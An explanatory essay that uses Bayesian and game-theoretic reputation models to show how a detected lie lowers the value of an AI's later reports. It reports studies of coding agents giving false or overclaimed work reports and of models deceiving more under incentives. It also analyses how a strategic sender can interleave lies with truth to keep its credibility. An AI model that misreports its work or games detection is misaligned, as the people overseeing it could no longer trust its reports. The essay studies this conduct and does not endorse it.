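# How detected AI deception degrades the value of later AI reports

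## What an AI report is worth, and how one lie changes it

AI systems increasingly tell people things that those people have not checked. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a programmer, reports that the tests pass. A diagnostic system gives the probability of a disease. In this document, a report is any statement by an AI system that someone may act on. People who catch a system deceiving them have reason to discount its later reports, including the true ones, because they need the reports only when they can't already tell what is true. Economists have modeled the same loss among human players since at least the early 1980s.

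False reports are common enough to matter in practice. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 work reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. Developers rarely follow each step of such work, so the report is often their main account of it.

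In the economic models, a sender knows something and reports it, and a receiver must decide what to do with the report. The sender has a type, a lasting character such as honest or strategic, which the receiver cannot see. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) defines a type as the characteristic of a player that is not common knowledge. The sender's reputation is the probability that the receiver gives to the honest type. Economists also use the word more loosely. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) explains that it can describe players who cooperate only because the first betrayal would end the cooperation. The probability is the more useful notion here because someone who has just caught an AI in a false report is very unsure what sort of player they face, and nobody in the looser kind of model has that doubt.

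### Is the code safe to deploy?

Suppose an AI inspects code and reports it as safe or unsafe, and an engineer then decides whether to deploy it. Of the code she receives, 80% is safe. Deploying safe code gains 1, deploying unsafe code loses 9, and not deploying gives 0. An honest AI reports what it finds. It recognises all the safe code but misses the flaw in 10% of the unsafe code, which it reports as safe. A strategic AI reports all code as safe. The engineer does not know which kind of AI she has, so she assigns a probability h to its being honest.

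Without any report she would not deploy, because deploying everything would bring 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, less than the 0 she gets by not deploying.

Now let her deploy whenever the AI reports "safe". All the safe code gets through and contributes 0.8. Unsafe code turns up 20% of the time and costs 9 whenever it gets through, so it would cost 1.8 on average if all of it did. An honest AI lets a tenth of it through and a strategic AI lets all of it through. The engineer must therefore expect the fraction 0.1h + (1 − h), which is 1 − 0.9h. Her average result is

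0.8 − 1.8(1 − 0.9h).

She would get 0 without the AI, so if this amount is positive, it is also what the report is worth to her. If it is negative, she does better to ignore the AI, and the report is worth 0.

This is the standard way to value information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that it makes possible, compared with the best decision made without it. This value can never be negative, because the receiver can always ignore the signal. If the receiver has other information, the AI's value is what it adds to that information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) likewise measures the improvement over a baseline set of information. An engineer with a good test suite would get less from the same AI if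 it mostly repeated what her tests had shown. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes the engineer knows only that 80% of code is safe.

A perfect inspector would be worth 0.8 to her. An AI she knew to be honest would be worth 0.62, because it would still miss some problems. If she were 95% sure the AI was honest (h = 0.95), it would be worth 0.54.

### After the first false "safe"

A program fails in service, and the engineer learns that the code was unsafe. The AI had called it safe. An honest AI does this with 10% of unsafe code and a strategic AI does it with all of it, so by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her new h is

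(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.095 / 0.145 = 0.66.

With that number in the value formula, the next report is worth 0.06. Her trust has fallen by less than a third, but the value of the AI's reports has fallen by almost nine tenths. A second false "safe" brings h to 0.16. The formula then gives a negative number, so the value is zero.

The report's value drops steeply because a safe deployment gains 1 and an unsafe one loses 9, so deploying makes sense only if the code is at least 90% likely to be safe. At h = 0.95, code that the AI calls safe is safe 96.5% of the time. At h = 0.66, it is safe 90.7% of the time, just above the threshold. The report becomes worthless at h = 0.62, even though the engineer still thinks the AI is more likely than not to be honest.

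Change the loss from unsafe code and the same reputation is worth something quite different:

| Reputation (h) | Value if the loss is 4 | Value if the loss is 9 | Value if the loss is 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 0.66 (one false "safe") | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.16 (two false "safe" reports) | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

At a loss of 4, the engineer would have no preference between her options without the AI, so even a small chance that it is honest helps her. At a loss of 19, the AI needs a reputation of about 0.88 before its report is worth anything. How useful a given level of trust is therefore depends on what people want to do with the report.

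Reliance, meaning whether the receiver acts on the report, is a separate measure. The engineer deploys at both h = 0.95 and h = 0.66, so someone watching only her decisions would conclude that the first false report had changed nothing and then, after a second one, that her trust had suddenly collapsed. Yang and colleagues, citing earlier research on coding assistants, similarly caution that a developer's acceptance of the output is not a sufficient measure of trust. More reliance is also not always better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's reliance with how often a rational decision-maker would side with the AI when the AI and the human disagree. People can rely on the AI more or less than this standard. An engineer who went on deploying at h = 0.16 would lose 0.74 per decision on average. Amin and colleagues treat such losses as a penalty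 for using the signal badly, separate from the signal's value.

### What moves the reputation, and what does not

The fall to 0.66 applies when the engineer does not know why the report was false. Suppose she can open the AI's work log, and that a strategic AI inspects code as carefully as an honest one. Both AIs then miss the flaw in 10% of unsafe code. In the other 90%, the strategic AI finds the flaw and reports "safe" anyway.

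If the log shows that the inspection had found the flaw, h falls to zero, because an honest AI never reports "safe" in that situation and the numerator in Bayes' rule becomes 0.95 × 0. Under that rule, no later evidence can raise h again. If the log shows that the inspection found nothing, both types would have produced the same log and the same false report equally often, so h stays at 0.95 and a report keeps its full value of 0.54. Before she opens the log, the engineer should put the chance of an innocent explanation at 69%. Later reports will be worth 0.37 to her on average if she looks (0.69 × 0.54) and 0.06 if she doesn't, so about two thirds of the damage in this example comes from not knowing the cause.

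Real evidence is rarely that conclusive. An honest AI might see a warning and wrongly dismiss it as a false alarm, leaving a log that looks damning. If that happened with one unsafe program in a hundred, the log would lower h to 0.17 instead of zero, still far too low for the report to be useful. When h starts at 0.95, the next report becomes worthless if a strategic AI is at least about twelve times as likely as an honest one to produce the evidence. A single unexplained false "safe" is ten times as likely to come from a strategic AI, which falls just short of that threshold.

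Good behaviour is only weak evidence that an AI is honest, because a strategic AI often behaves well too. Suppose the engineer's h is 0.66 and the AI then gives fifty correct "safe" reports on safe code. An honest AI and a strategic one would both have given all fifty, so the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule and h stays at 0.66. The reports surprise nobody, since a strategic AI gives up nothing by making them. In Mailath and Samuelson's main example, by contrast, a firm can build a reputation by repeatedly making a costly effort. Each time it does, customers who expected it to cut corners are surprised, and they raise the probability that it is a firm that always makes the effort.

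If the engineer never finds out whether the code was safe, a long run of "safe" reports should worry her. An honest AI would report "unsafe" on 18% of projects, so the chance that it gives twenty "safe" reports in a row is about 2%. Twenty such reports, all unverified, would lower h from 0.95 to 0.26.

Without an independent check on the code, a report of "unsafe" would restore the AI's reputation. In the example it does so completely, because the strategic AI never reports "unsafe". This complete recovery depends on the strategic AI following a simple fixed rule, which makes it what economists call a commitment type. A sender that thought ahead would occasionally issue a warning to pass for honest.

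### Lies, deception and honest mistakes

The log in the example made it possible to tell whether the AI knew its false report was false. Ordinary language has several words for false reports, and they differ in meaning.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying in philosophy has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that other person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, but the comrade happens to be there, so what he told them is true. Someone who sincerely but wrongly asserts that the enemy has terrible weapons has not lied, because they believe what they are saying.

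*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) gives definitions that fit the sender and receiver models. Sobel defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it doesn't refer to the audience. He cites some support for this from an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who asked people to judge eight short stories. The speaker's belief in the statement had the most influence on whether people called it a lie.

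Sobel defines deception by its effect on the receiver's beliefs. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left those beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, the belief it produces must be a mixture of the belief the other message would have produced and some belief that rules out the truth altogether. If code can only be safe or unsafe, calling unsafe code safe is deceptive when calling it unsafe would have made the receiver think it more likely to be unsafe. Sobel adds a third notion, damage, for a message that leads the receiver to a worse decision than another available message would have.

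As the AI's reputation falls, its lies stop being damaging and eventually stop being deceptive. Take a strategic AI that has found a flaw and reports "safe". At h = 0.95, this lie is deceptive because it leaves the engineer thinking there is a 3.5% chance that the code is unsafe, when a truthful report would have made her certain. It is also damaging, because she deploys the code and loses 9. At h = 0.16, the lie is still deceptive, because it leaves her thinking there is an 18% chance that the code is unsafe, when the truth would have changed her beliefs. But it does no damage, because she doesn't deploy whatever the AI reports. Once she ignores the reports completely, the lie no longer deceives her either. Sobel treats it as an essential property of deception that a receiver can avoid it by ignoring the sender. But an engineer who does this also leaves good code undeployed.

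A lie can fail to deceive even a receiver who is listening. If everyone knows that sellers exaggerate and discounts their claims by the right amount, the claims are still lies, but nobody ends up with a false belief. A true statement can also deceive. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman's boyfriend asks if she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that her former boyfriend has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before.

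An honest mistake is a false report by a sender that was trying to be accurate. Sobel's basic model excludes honest mistakes because its sender always observes the truth. The concept is essential for analyzing AI systems, and it also creates most of the difficulty.

### Applying the words to an AI

With people, deception means causing a false belief on purpose, but it is disputed whether AI systems have purposes or beliefs. One response is to apply the full concept to AI anyway. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, argues that deceiving requires misleading someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. Researchers who cannot show both should be careful with the word. Another response is to define deception by behavior. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) counts a system as deceptive if it systematically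 induces false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and holds that this can be identified even if AI systems strictly speaking have no beliefs or goals.

Behavioural definitions of deception can be too broad. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. Anyone judging by that record alone would call the machine a deceiver, even though neither the falsity of the report nor any gain from it influenced what the machine reported.

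A definition of lying that depends on beliefs is hard to apply, because it is hard to establish what a language model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) instructed Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then insisted that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. They think the instruction had probably changed what the model believed, in which case its false statements about itself were not lies. Written reasoning that states an intention to deceive is much better evidence, and they accept it as generally unambiguous where it exists, but a model can also mislead without writing down that intention.

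The engineer needs to settle little of this to value the next report. The formula has no term for intention. It uses only how often each type of AI calls unsafe code safe, so a reporter that answers at random is worth as little to her as one that deceives deliberately. Where the purpose came from doesn't affect the value either. In a September 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), Anthropic described its model Mythos 5.1 as more often going along with instructions "to assert claims it knows to be false". The purpose then belongs to whoever wrote the instructions, but that doesn't make the person reading the claim any better off.

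Intention matters when she has to predict what the AI will do in new circumstances. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, that suggests a habit. A deceiver that tracks what its audience believes would change its approach, and evidence about how it used to lie would soon be out of date.

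A workable definition of deception by AI systems is behaviour that works as if its purpose were to cause a false belief, and the practical test is to compare a system's report with the information the system had. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, with twelve models on five reviewing tasks, including a go/no-go check before the release of a payments service. They counted a response as an overclaim, regardless of intent, if the agent's own transcript contradicted it, for instance if the agent claimed to have read a file it never opened. Agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates do not apply to all agent work.

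The same experiment suggests that real errors are less revealing than the ones in the example. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. If those were the miss rates of two types of AI, one missed defect would lower h only from 0.95 to 0.91. A false claim about which files the AI had read would be far stronger evidence than a missed defect.

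Records do not always show whether a false report was a lie or a mistake. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. They did not, because the routine meant to run the commands discarded all of them. The agent could see the faulty routine, so in a sense it had the information. It had also made a real change that looked as if it should work. Most people would call that a mistake, but a criterion based only on whether the records support the claim would group it with much worse behavior.

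Varying what an AI stands to gain can help show whether its false reports serve a purpose. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version added some pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict of goals. The models had the relevant facts in both versions, so if false reports came only from inability, the addition should have made little difference. Instead, deception rose in every model on every family of tasks. This fits the description of an AI acting "as if it had that purpose", but it also makes it harder to treat an AI's type as a lasting character. In long tasks with several stages, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.09% of neutral runs and 99.64% of runs with the inducement, while Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.29% and 83.33%. A receiver who ranked the two by their conduct in the neutral runs would have had them in the wrong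 order for the induced ones.

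## Models of repeated advice in which every lie comes to light

The *DecepEval* results suggest that an AI's honesty depends partly on what it stands to gain. Economists usually start with the extreme case, a sender that tells the truth only when doing so benefits it, and work out how much a receiver can still learn from its reports. In the models below, the receiver always discovers the truth after acting, so it detects every lie. Lies that can pass for honest mistakes require different models.

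### A single exchange

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analysed cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver cannot check on arrival. Suppose an official knows the right budget for a project, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The minister wants to set that budget, but the official wants 0.1 more. If the minister took every figure at face value, the official would add 0.1 to it. If the minister subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the official would add 0.2, and so on, so the minister cannot rely on any exact figure the official gives.

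A vague report can be believed. Suppose the official says "low" if the right budget is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The minister then sets the budget at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the right figure is exactly 0.3, the official would like 0.4, which is halfway between those two budgets, and so has no preference between the words. If the right figure is lower, the official does better by saying "low", and if it is higher, by saying "high". Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so economists call this an equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired a faulty part of the proof and confirmed the theorem.

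The intervals get coarser as interests diverge. If the minister's loss is the square of the error, the average loss is 0.083 with no report and 0.031 with the low/high report, so the minister keeps 63% of the value of a fully revealing report. If the official wanted only 0.05 extra, three intervals would be possible and the minister could keep 81%. If the official wants 0.25 extra or more, no report can be informative.

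The remaining outcome is babbling, in which the sender's messages are uninformative and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is always an equilibrium of cheap talk, even between parties who could do better, because the receiver has no reason to heed uninformative messages and the sender has no reason to inform a receiver who ignores them.

The strategic AI in the earlier example wants the engineer to deploy its code whether or not it is safe. If she knew she was dealing with such an AI, she could learn nothing from a single exchange, because it would send whichever message made her more willing to deploy, for safe and unsafe code alike. Its reports were worth something to her only because she thought it might be honest.

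### Friends and enemies

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a repeated relationship in which the receiver is unsure of the sender's motives. The sender is either a friend, who wants the receiver to decide well, or an enemy, who wants the receiver to decide badly. The friend tells the truth, and the enemy often does too, because a lie does more damage later, when the receiver trusts the sender and the decision matters more.

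In a five-round example, the receiver chooses each round between two options that are equally likely to be right. She wins the stake if she chooses correctly and loses it otherwise, and an enemy's payoff is the opposite of hers. The stakes are 1, 1, 1, 10 and 1, and she starts out 80% sure that the sender is a friend. An enemy does best by telling the truth for three rounds, losing 3, and then lying in the fourth to gain 10. Lying in the first round would gain 1 and nothing afterwards.

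The receiver can work all this out and should still follow the advice in the fourth round, because she has an 80% chance of winning 10 and a 20% chance of losing 10, an average gain of 6. The three true reports have not changed that 80%, just as fifty correct "safe" reports did not change the engineer's opinion of her AI.

True reports build credibility when an enemy might have lied instead. Suppose the receiver starts out 30% sure that the sender is a friend, and there are two rounds, with stakes of 1 and 4. If an enemy always told the truth in the first round, a true report would leave her belief at 30%, too low for her to listen in the second, so the enemy would gain nothing by telling the truth. If an enemy always lied in the first round, a true report would prove friendship, so the enemy would do better to tell the truth. In equilibrium, the enemy tells the truth in the first round with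 probability 3/7. A true report then raises her belief from 30% to 50%, because an enemy would have lied more than half the time.

After the first lie, the receiver's belief that the sender is a friend falls to zero and stays there. A friend who knows the truth never lies, so one lie proves that the sender is an enemy. The work log was similarly conclusive when it showed that the AI had found the flaw. Later reports from a known enemy are worth nothing to the receiver. The enemy also gains nothing from her attention, because their interests are exactly opposed and no arrangement would be better for both of them than silence.

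### Never believing a liar again

A receiver can also threaten permanent disbelief when she knows the sender's motives perfectly well. In a strategy that Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) discuss in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes the sender until she catches it in a lie. After that they "babble" forever, meaning that the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Kivinen and Kuzmics connect this strategy with the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you" and its German equivalent, which warns, in their translation, that once someone lies, "no one will believe them, even if they tell the truth".

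Whether this deters a lie depends on what the sender would lose. Let v be the sender's gain in each round in which the receiver believes it instead of ignoring it, and let g be the extra gain from one lie. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, says how much the next round counts compared with this one. A lie brings g now and costs v in every later round, which adds up to

dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d).

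The sender does not gain overall from lying if g is no larger than this sum, or equivalently if the discount factor d is at least g/(g + v). With g = 5 and v = 1, d must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. The discount factor can also be read as the chance that the relationship lasts another round. A chance of 5/6 means five more rounds on average, over which the sender would lose 5, the same amount the lie gained.

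The condition has to hold in the most tempting round. At d = 0.9 and v = 1, the threat deters lies worth up to 9. A sender that can gain 20 by lying will do so, however many smaller temptations it has resisted, much as Sobel's enemy waited for the round with a stake of 10.

If both sides know which round is the last, the threat of being ignored after a lie can fail to deter lying in any round. In the last round, the sender has no future credibility to protect, so the receiver has no reason to listen if a single exchange allows only babbling (messages that carry no information). The sender then has nothing to lose by lying in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Sobel's model avoids this problem because the receiver thinks the sender may be a friend, so she has a reason to listen even in the last round.

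The size of v also depends on what the receiver would do without the sender. The engineer in the earlier example refuses to deploy unless she has a report she can trust, so an AI that wants deployment loses when she ignores it. If she lost 3 instead of 9 from deploying unsafe code, she would gain 0.2 on average by deploying everything without reading the reports. The AI would then get every deployment it wanted even if she ignored its reports, so the threat of being disbelieved could not deter it from lying.

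### Both sides would rather start talking again

Game theorists normally test a threat by asking whether each player would want to carry it out, given what the other player is doing. A strategy that passes this test after every possible history is called subgame perfect. The threat of permanent disbelief passes, because babbling is an equilibrium. By the folk theorem, patient enough players can then sustain almost any outcome, including the receiver's best one, however much their interests conflict.

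Kivinen and Kuzmics object that the two sides can talk after a lie is discovered. A parent who catches a child lying may recite the proverb that liars are not believed, but does not want to disbelieve the child for life. If both sides would gain by forgiving the lie and starting again, they probably will, so a sender who expects forgiveness has little reason to fear being caught.

Their simplest model is a yes-or-no game, which fits a decision about deployment. The receiver gets 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and the sender gets 1 whenever the receiver deploys. Two thirds of the code is unsafe. If the sender reports truthfully and the receiver believes it, she gets 1 per round and the sender gets 1/3. With babbling, she never deploys, so she gets 2/3 and the sender gets nothing. The threat of babbling would deter lies at any discount factor of 0.75 or higher, since a lie gains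 the sender 1 (g) and each later round of babbling loses it 1/3 (v). But once a lie has triggered the babbling, both would be better off going back to honest reports.

So they also require the agreement to be weakly renegotiation-proof, a condition from Farrell and Maskin's 1989 work on repeated games. This means that no situation the agreement can lead to, including a punishment, is worse for both sides than another situation it can lead to. A punishment must therefore hurt the liar without leaving the punisher worse off than before the lie.

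The theorem has two main assumptions about the decision. First, the receiver has exactly one best action for each state of the world, and it differs from state to state. Second, the sender's interests sometimes conflict with the receiver's, so that the sender would prefer an action that is right for a different state. Under these conditions, every renegotiation-proof agreement leaves the receiver short of her best payoff by at least a fixed amount, however patient the players are.

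When the players can renegotiate, an agreement that gave the receiver her best payoff would need a punishment that was just as good for her, or she would agree to drop it. Only truthful reports that she fully believes are that good for her, and they can't serve as a punishment because the sender can profit by lying when she believes the reports. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two players can sustain full cooperation even when they can renegotiate. The player who cheated makes amends by cooperating for a while as the other defects, which gives the victim a higher payoff than ordinary cooperation. No punishment can give the receiver a similar gain, because she already gets the truth and uses it exactly as she likes.

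What can hold is a compromise. In normal rounds the sender tells the truth, and the receiver sometimes gives it what it wants anyway. In the yes-or-no game she follows the report three quarters of the time and deploys regardless in the remaining quarter. If the sender lies, a punishment phase begins. The sender is again truthful, but now the receiver follows the report only half the time and otherwise refuses to deploy. The phase lasts for a limited number of rounds and starts again if the sender lies during it. These are the average payoffs per round at the best compromise for the receiver, which real agreements can approach but not quite reach:

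| | Receiver | Sender |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports, fully believed | 1 | 1/3 |
| Babbling | 2/3 | 0 |
| Compromise | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Punishment after a lie | 5/6 | 1/6 |

The receiver gets as much in the punishment phase as in the compromise, so the sender cannot persuade her to abandon the punishment by arguing that both would gain. The receiver must also keep to the compromise. If she uses the reports purely to her own advantage, the sender punishes her by mixing some false "safe" reports with true ones for a while.

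In this example, renegotiation halves the receiver's gain from honest advice. She gets 2/3 with no advice, 1 with honest advice, and 5/6 with renegotiation. The share of the gain she can keep depends heavily on how often interests conflict. If 90% of the code were unsafe, she could keep only about 18% of the gain.

The budget example gives a much more favourable result. There, the efficient compromise is for the official to report the right figure and for the minister to add less than half of the extra that the official wants. If the official lies, the minister imposes a ceiling for a time and treats any higher figure as if it were the ceiling. The percentages below show how much of the value of perfectly honest advice the minister keeps, assuming that both are very patient:

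| Extra that the official wants | Single exchange, at best | Repeated advice with an efficient compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | over 99% |
| 0.1 | 63% | over 97% |
| 0.25 | 0 | over 81% |
| Unlimited | 0 | up to about 80% |

Repetition therefore helps the minister a great deal, even though the threat of permanent disbelief is not credible. The same outcome can arise without strict honesty if the official exaggerates by an agreed amount and the minister pretends to believe it.

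For convenience, Kivinen and Kuzmics start with the strong assumption that each side sees the other's entire strategy after every round. They then show that the theorem still holds if both sides see only the truth, the message and the action, and so do the budget results. The compromise in the yes-or-no game holds under a slightly looser definition, in which the parties renegotiate only if both would gain more than some small amount.

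A more important assumption for AI is that the receiver has no other source of advice. The model describes a politician who cannot fire the only official with the relevant knowledge. An engineer who can switch to an equally good AI loses nothing by dropping the one that lied, and she has no reason to take it back. The paper's counterexample works the same way. If the receiver is indifferent between two actions and one of them hurts the sender, she can punish the sender without hurting herself, and she may again be able to get her best payoff. An organisation might also commit itself to punishing lies through a procurement rule that no single manager can waive. The objection is strongest where people depend on one system and each can quietly decide to start using it again.

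A compromise with an AI is also hard to picture. With human advisers, a customer might pay a trusted seller a little too much, or a federal government might approve some local projects it would rather refuse. To compromise, the engineer in the yes-or-no game would have to deploy a quarter of the code that the AI had truthfully reported as unsafe. Few engineers would agree to that, and they would be right to refuse where unsafe code would do serious harm.

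### Senders who dislike lying

In the models so far, the sender has been either a perfect friend to the receiver or purely self-interested. Many people fall in between and dislike lying without refusing to do it. In *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, Pei (2023) models a patient sender who has a fixed cost of lying that only the sender knows. The sender meets a long series of receivers, each of whom sees the whole record and cares only about her own decision. Persuading a receiver to take the action the sender favours is worth 1 to the sender. A sender with a lying cost below 1 would deceive a receiver who trusted them, while a sender with a higher cost, whom Pei calls ethical, would not.

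Suppose the favourable action is right 30% of the time. If the receivers knew the sender's exact lying cost and it was below 1, the sender's average payoff could never exceed 0.3, which it would get by always telling the truth. If they are uncertain about the cost, the sender can do better by imitating the most scrupulous type they consider possible. By a formula in an earlier draft, Pei (2020), *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, a sender that does not mind lying can average up to about 0.49 if the receivers think its cost might be as high as 0.5, and 0.58 if they think it might be as high as 0.9.

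The receivers may get none of this benefit. As the highest possible cost approaches 1, the sender's best average approaches 0.6. At that level half of its favourable recommendations are false, so a receiver who gains 1 from a right decision and loses 1 from a wrong one does no better by following them than by ignoring them. Reports can therefore be worth nothing even when there is some chance that the sender has scruples.

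A lie also need not destroy belief for good in this model. In some periods of the equilibria that Pei constructs in the 2020 draft, even the most scrupulous type sometimes lies, though less often than the others, and a sender can exploit its reputation and then rebuild it. In Sobel's model, belief collapses after a lie because the friend never lies. Suppose instead that a receiver gives even odds to two types, one that lies 20% of the time when tempted and one that lies 60% of the time. A lie lowers her belief in the more scrupulous type from 50% to 25%. One truthful report under temptation raises it to 40%, and a second raises it to 57%.

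If the sender can only recommend actions, less ethical senders are worse off when receivers think the sender might be extremely averse to lying. Moderately ethical senders can then do well by imitating the type that never lies. This leaves them little reason to lie occasionally, so less ethical senders cannot lie and still pass for moderately ethical ones. Pei calls this an outside option effect. It disappears if the sender can also send a free message at the outset declaring whether it is ethical, because the types can then separate in the first round.

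Even a perfectly honest sender may not be trusted. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a firm that announces what quality it will deliver. An honest firm always keeps its word, while an opportunistic firm can break it. Customers can see whether the firm kept its past promises. Yet in one equilibrium, customers take any promise of high quality as a sign of opportunism. The honest firm therefore promises low quality and delivers it, so customers don't buy and it earns nothing.

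This trap disappears if, in each round, there is a small chance that the firm can supply only high quality and an equally small chance that it can supply only low quality. An honest firm must then sometimes promise high quality, so customers can no longer treat the promise as proof of bad faith. Whenever customers distrust such a promise and the firm keeps it, their opinion of the firm improves, so the distrust can last only a limited number of rounds. In one example, where high quality is worth supplying half the time and each restriction has a 1% chance, a patient firm can count on a payoff of at least 0.46 per round, compared with an ideal of 0.5. The result extends to sellers who describe quality they have already observed, which is closer to an AI reporting on its own work. People can come to believe an honest AI's reports of "safe" in the same way if they expect honest AIs to make such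 reports often.

### Repeated interaction as a reason for an AI to be honest

Anthropic borrows an idea from these models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its AI, Claude. It argues that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game" because it talks to so many people, so a lie that seems justified in a single conversation could badly damage people's trust in Claude afterwards.

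The deterrence condition is easier to meet when more people learn of a lie. Suppose a lie to one person brings the sender a benefit of 5, and n people hear about it, each of whom would otherwise have given the sender a benefit of 1 per round by believing its reports. The future loss is then nd/(1 − d). For honesty to be the better choice, the discount factor d must be at least 0.83 with one listener, 0.33 with ten and about 0.005 with a thousand. This calculation assumes that all n people stop listening, whereas Anthropic claims only that trust would suffer severely. It also doesn't specify whether the model that lied or its developer bears the loss.

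Anthropic's argument concerns well-meant lies more than selfish ones. Many people think it is fine to say they love a gift they dislike, but the constitution rules out even white lies of this kind for Claude. It treats honesty as close to an absolute rule, though not quite one. A sender that fitted this description would resemble Pei's types with very high lying costs, and a single proven lie would be strong evidence that the description was wrong. Anthropic warns on the constitution's public page that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals.

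The constitution also gives reasons for honesty that don't depend on repetition. Honesty is a core part of human ethics, and people will need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential. These reasons matter because the repeated-game argument gives a sender no reason to avoid a lie that nobody will ever discover.

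## Models in which a lie can pass for an honest mistake

An AI that tries to be accurate still makes mistakes, so someone who learns that a report was false often can't tell whether the AI lied. Economists call this imperfect monitoring, meaning that the receiver sees outcomes that depend partly on the sender's conduct and partly on luck. In Sobel's model of friends and enemies, the first lie ends the sender's credibility. But when honest mistakes are common, a liar can keep some credibility for a long time, and honest senders lose some of theirs through bad luck.

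### How long a liar can last

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose own information is unreliable, such as company insiders and market gurus, who can profit by moving prices with a false announcement. The public can't be sure whether a failed forecast was a lie or an honest mistake, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out. They alternate between telling the truth to build a reputation and lying to exploit it.

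Suppose a sender's information is right 90% of the time. An honest sender passes it on and is wrong in 10% of reports. A dishonest sender reverses it a quarter of the time and is wrong in 30% of reports. If a receiver is 80% sure that the sender is honest, one wrong report lowers her confidence to 57%, and it then takes five correct reports in a row to bring it back above 80%.

The extra errors do add up, though, and after about 40 reports from this dishonest sender, the receiver would typically be 99% sure that it is dishonest. A sender can delay this by lying less. If it lies 1% of the time, 10.8% of its reports are wrong, and the receiver would need about 17,000 reports to be as sure. No single engineer will check that many, but a developer that pooled all its users' records might do so quickly.

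Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a player in such a model cannot indefinitely keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be in its interest if everyone knew its type. The intuition is that a strategic sender with a secure reputation for honesty could lie with almost no damage to that reputation, because one more error would hardly change anyone's mind. It would therefore lie more often, and its record would eventually reveal that it was strategic. The theorem does not limit how long this takes, however, and in practice it may matter more whether exposure takes 40 reports or 17,000 than that it is certain to happen eventually.

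### An agent that states its confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that tells a user how likely it is to complete a task. In the paper's numerical version, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort that lowers her payoff by 0.5, or delegate it for a fee of 0.1. The agent succeeds 85% of the time on tasks that are easy for it and 15% of the time on hard ones. It observes which kind of task it has, then reports either high or low confidence.

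An honest agent reports truthfully. A strategic agent chooses whichever report will earn it more fees over two rounds, and it collects the fee whether it succeeds or fails. The user would be left with 0.5 if she did the task herself, so she should delegate only if the chance of success is above 60%. She learns how well the agent does only if she delegates.

She is unsure about both the agent's ability and its honesty. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. One outcome can move her two beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose she starts with a 50% belief that the agent is able and a 50% belief that it is honest, and expects strategic agents to report high confidence every time. If the agent reports high confidence and succeeds, her belief that it is able rises to 75%, but her belief that it is honest falls to 46%, because strategic agents send more of the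 high reports. If it reports high confidence and fails, her belief that it is able falls to 36% and her belief that it is honest falls to 13%.

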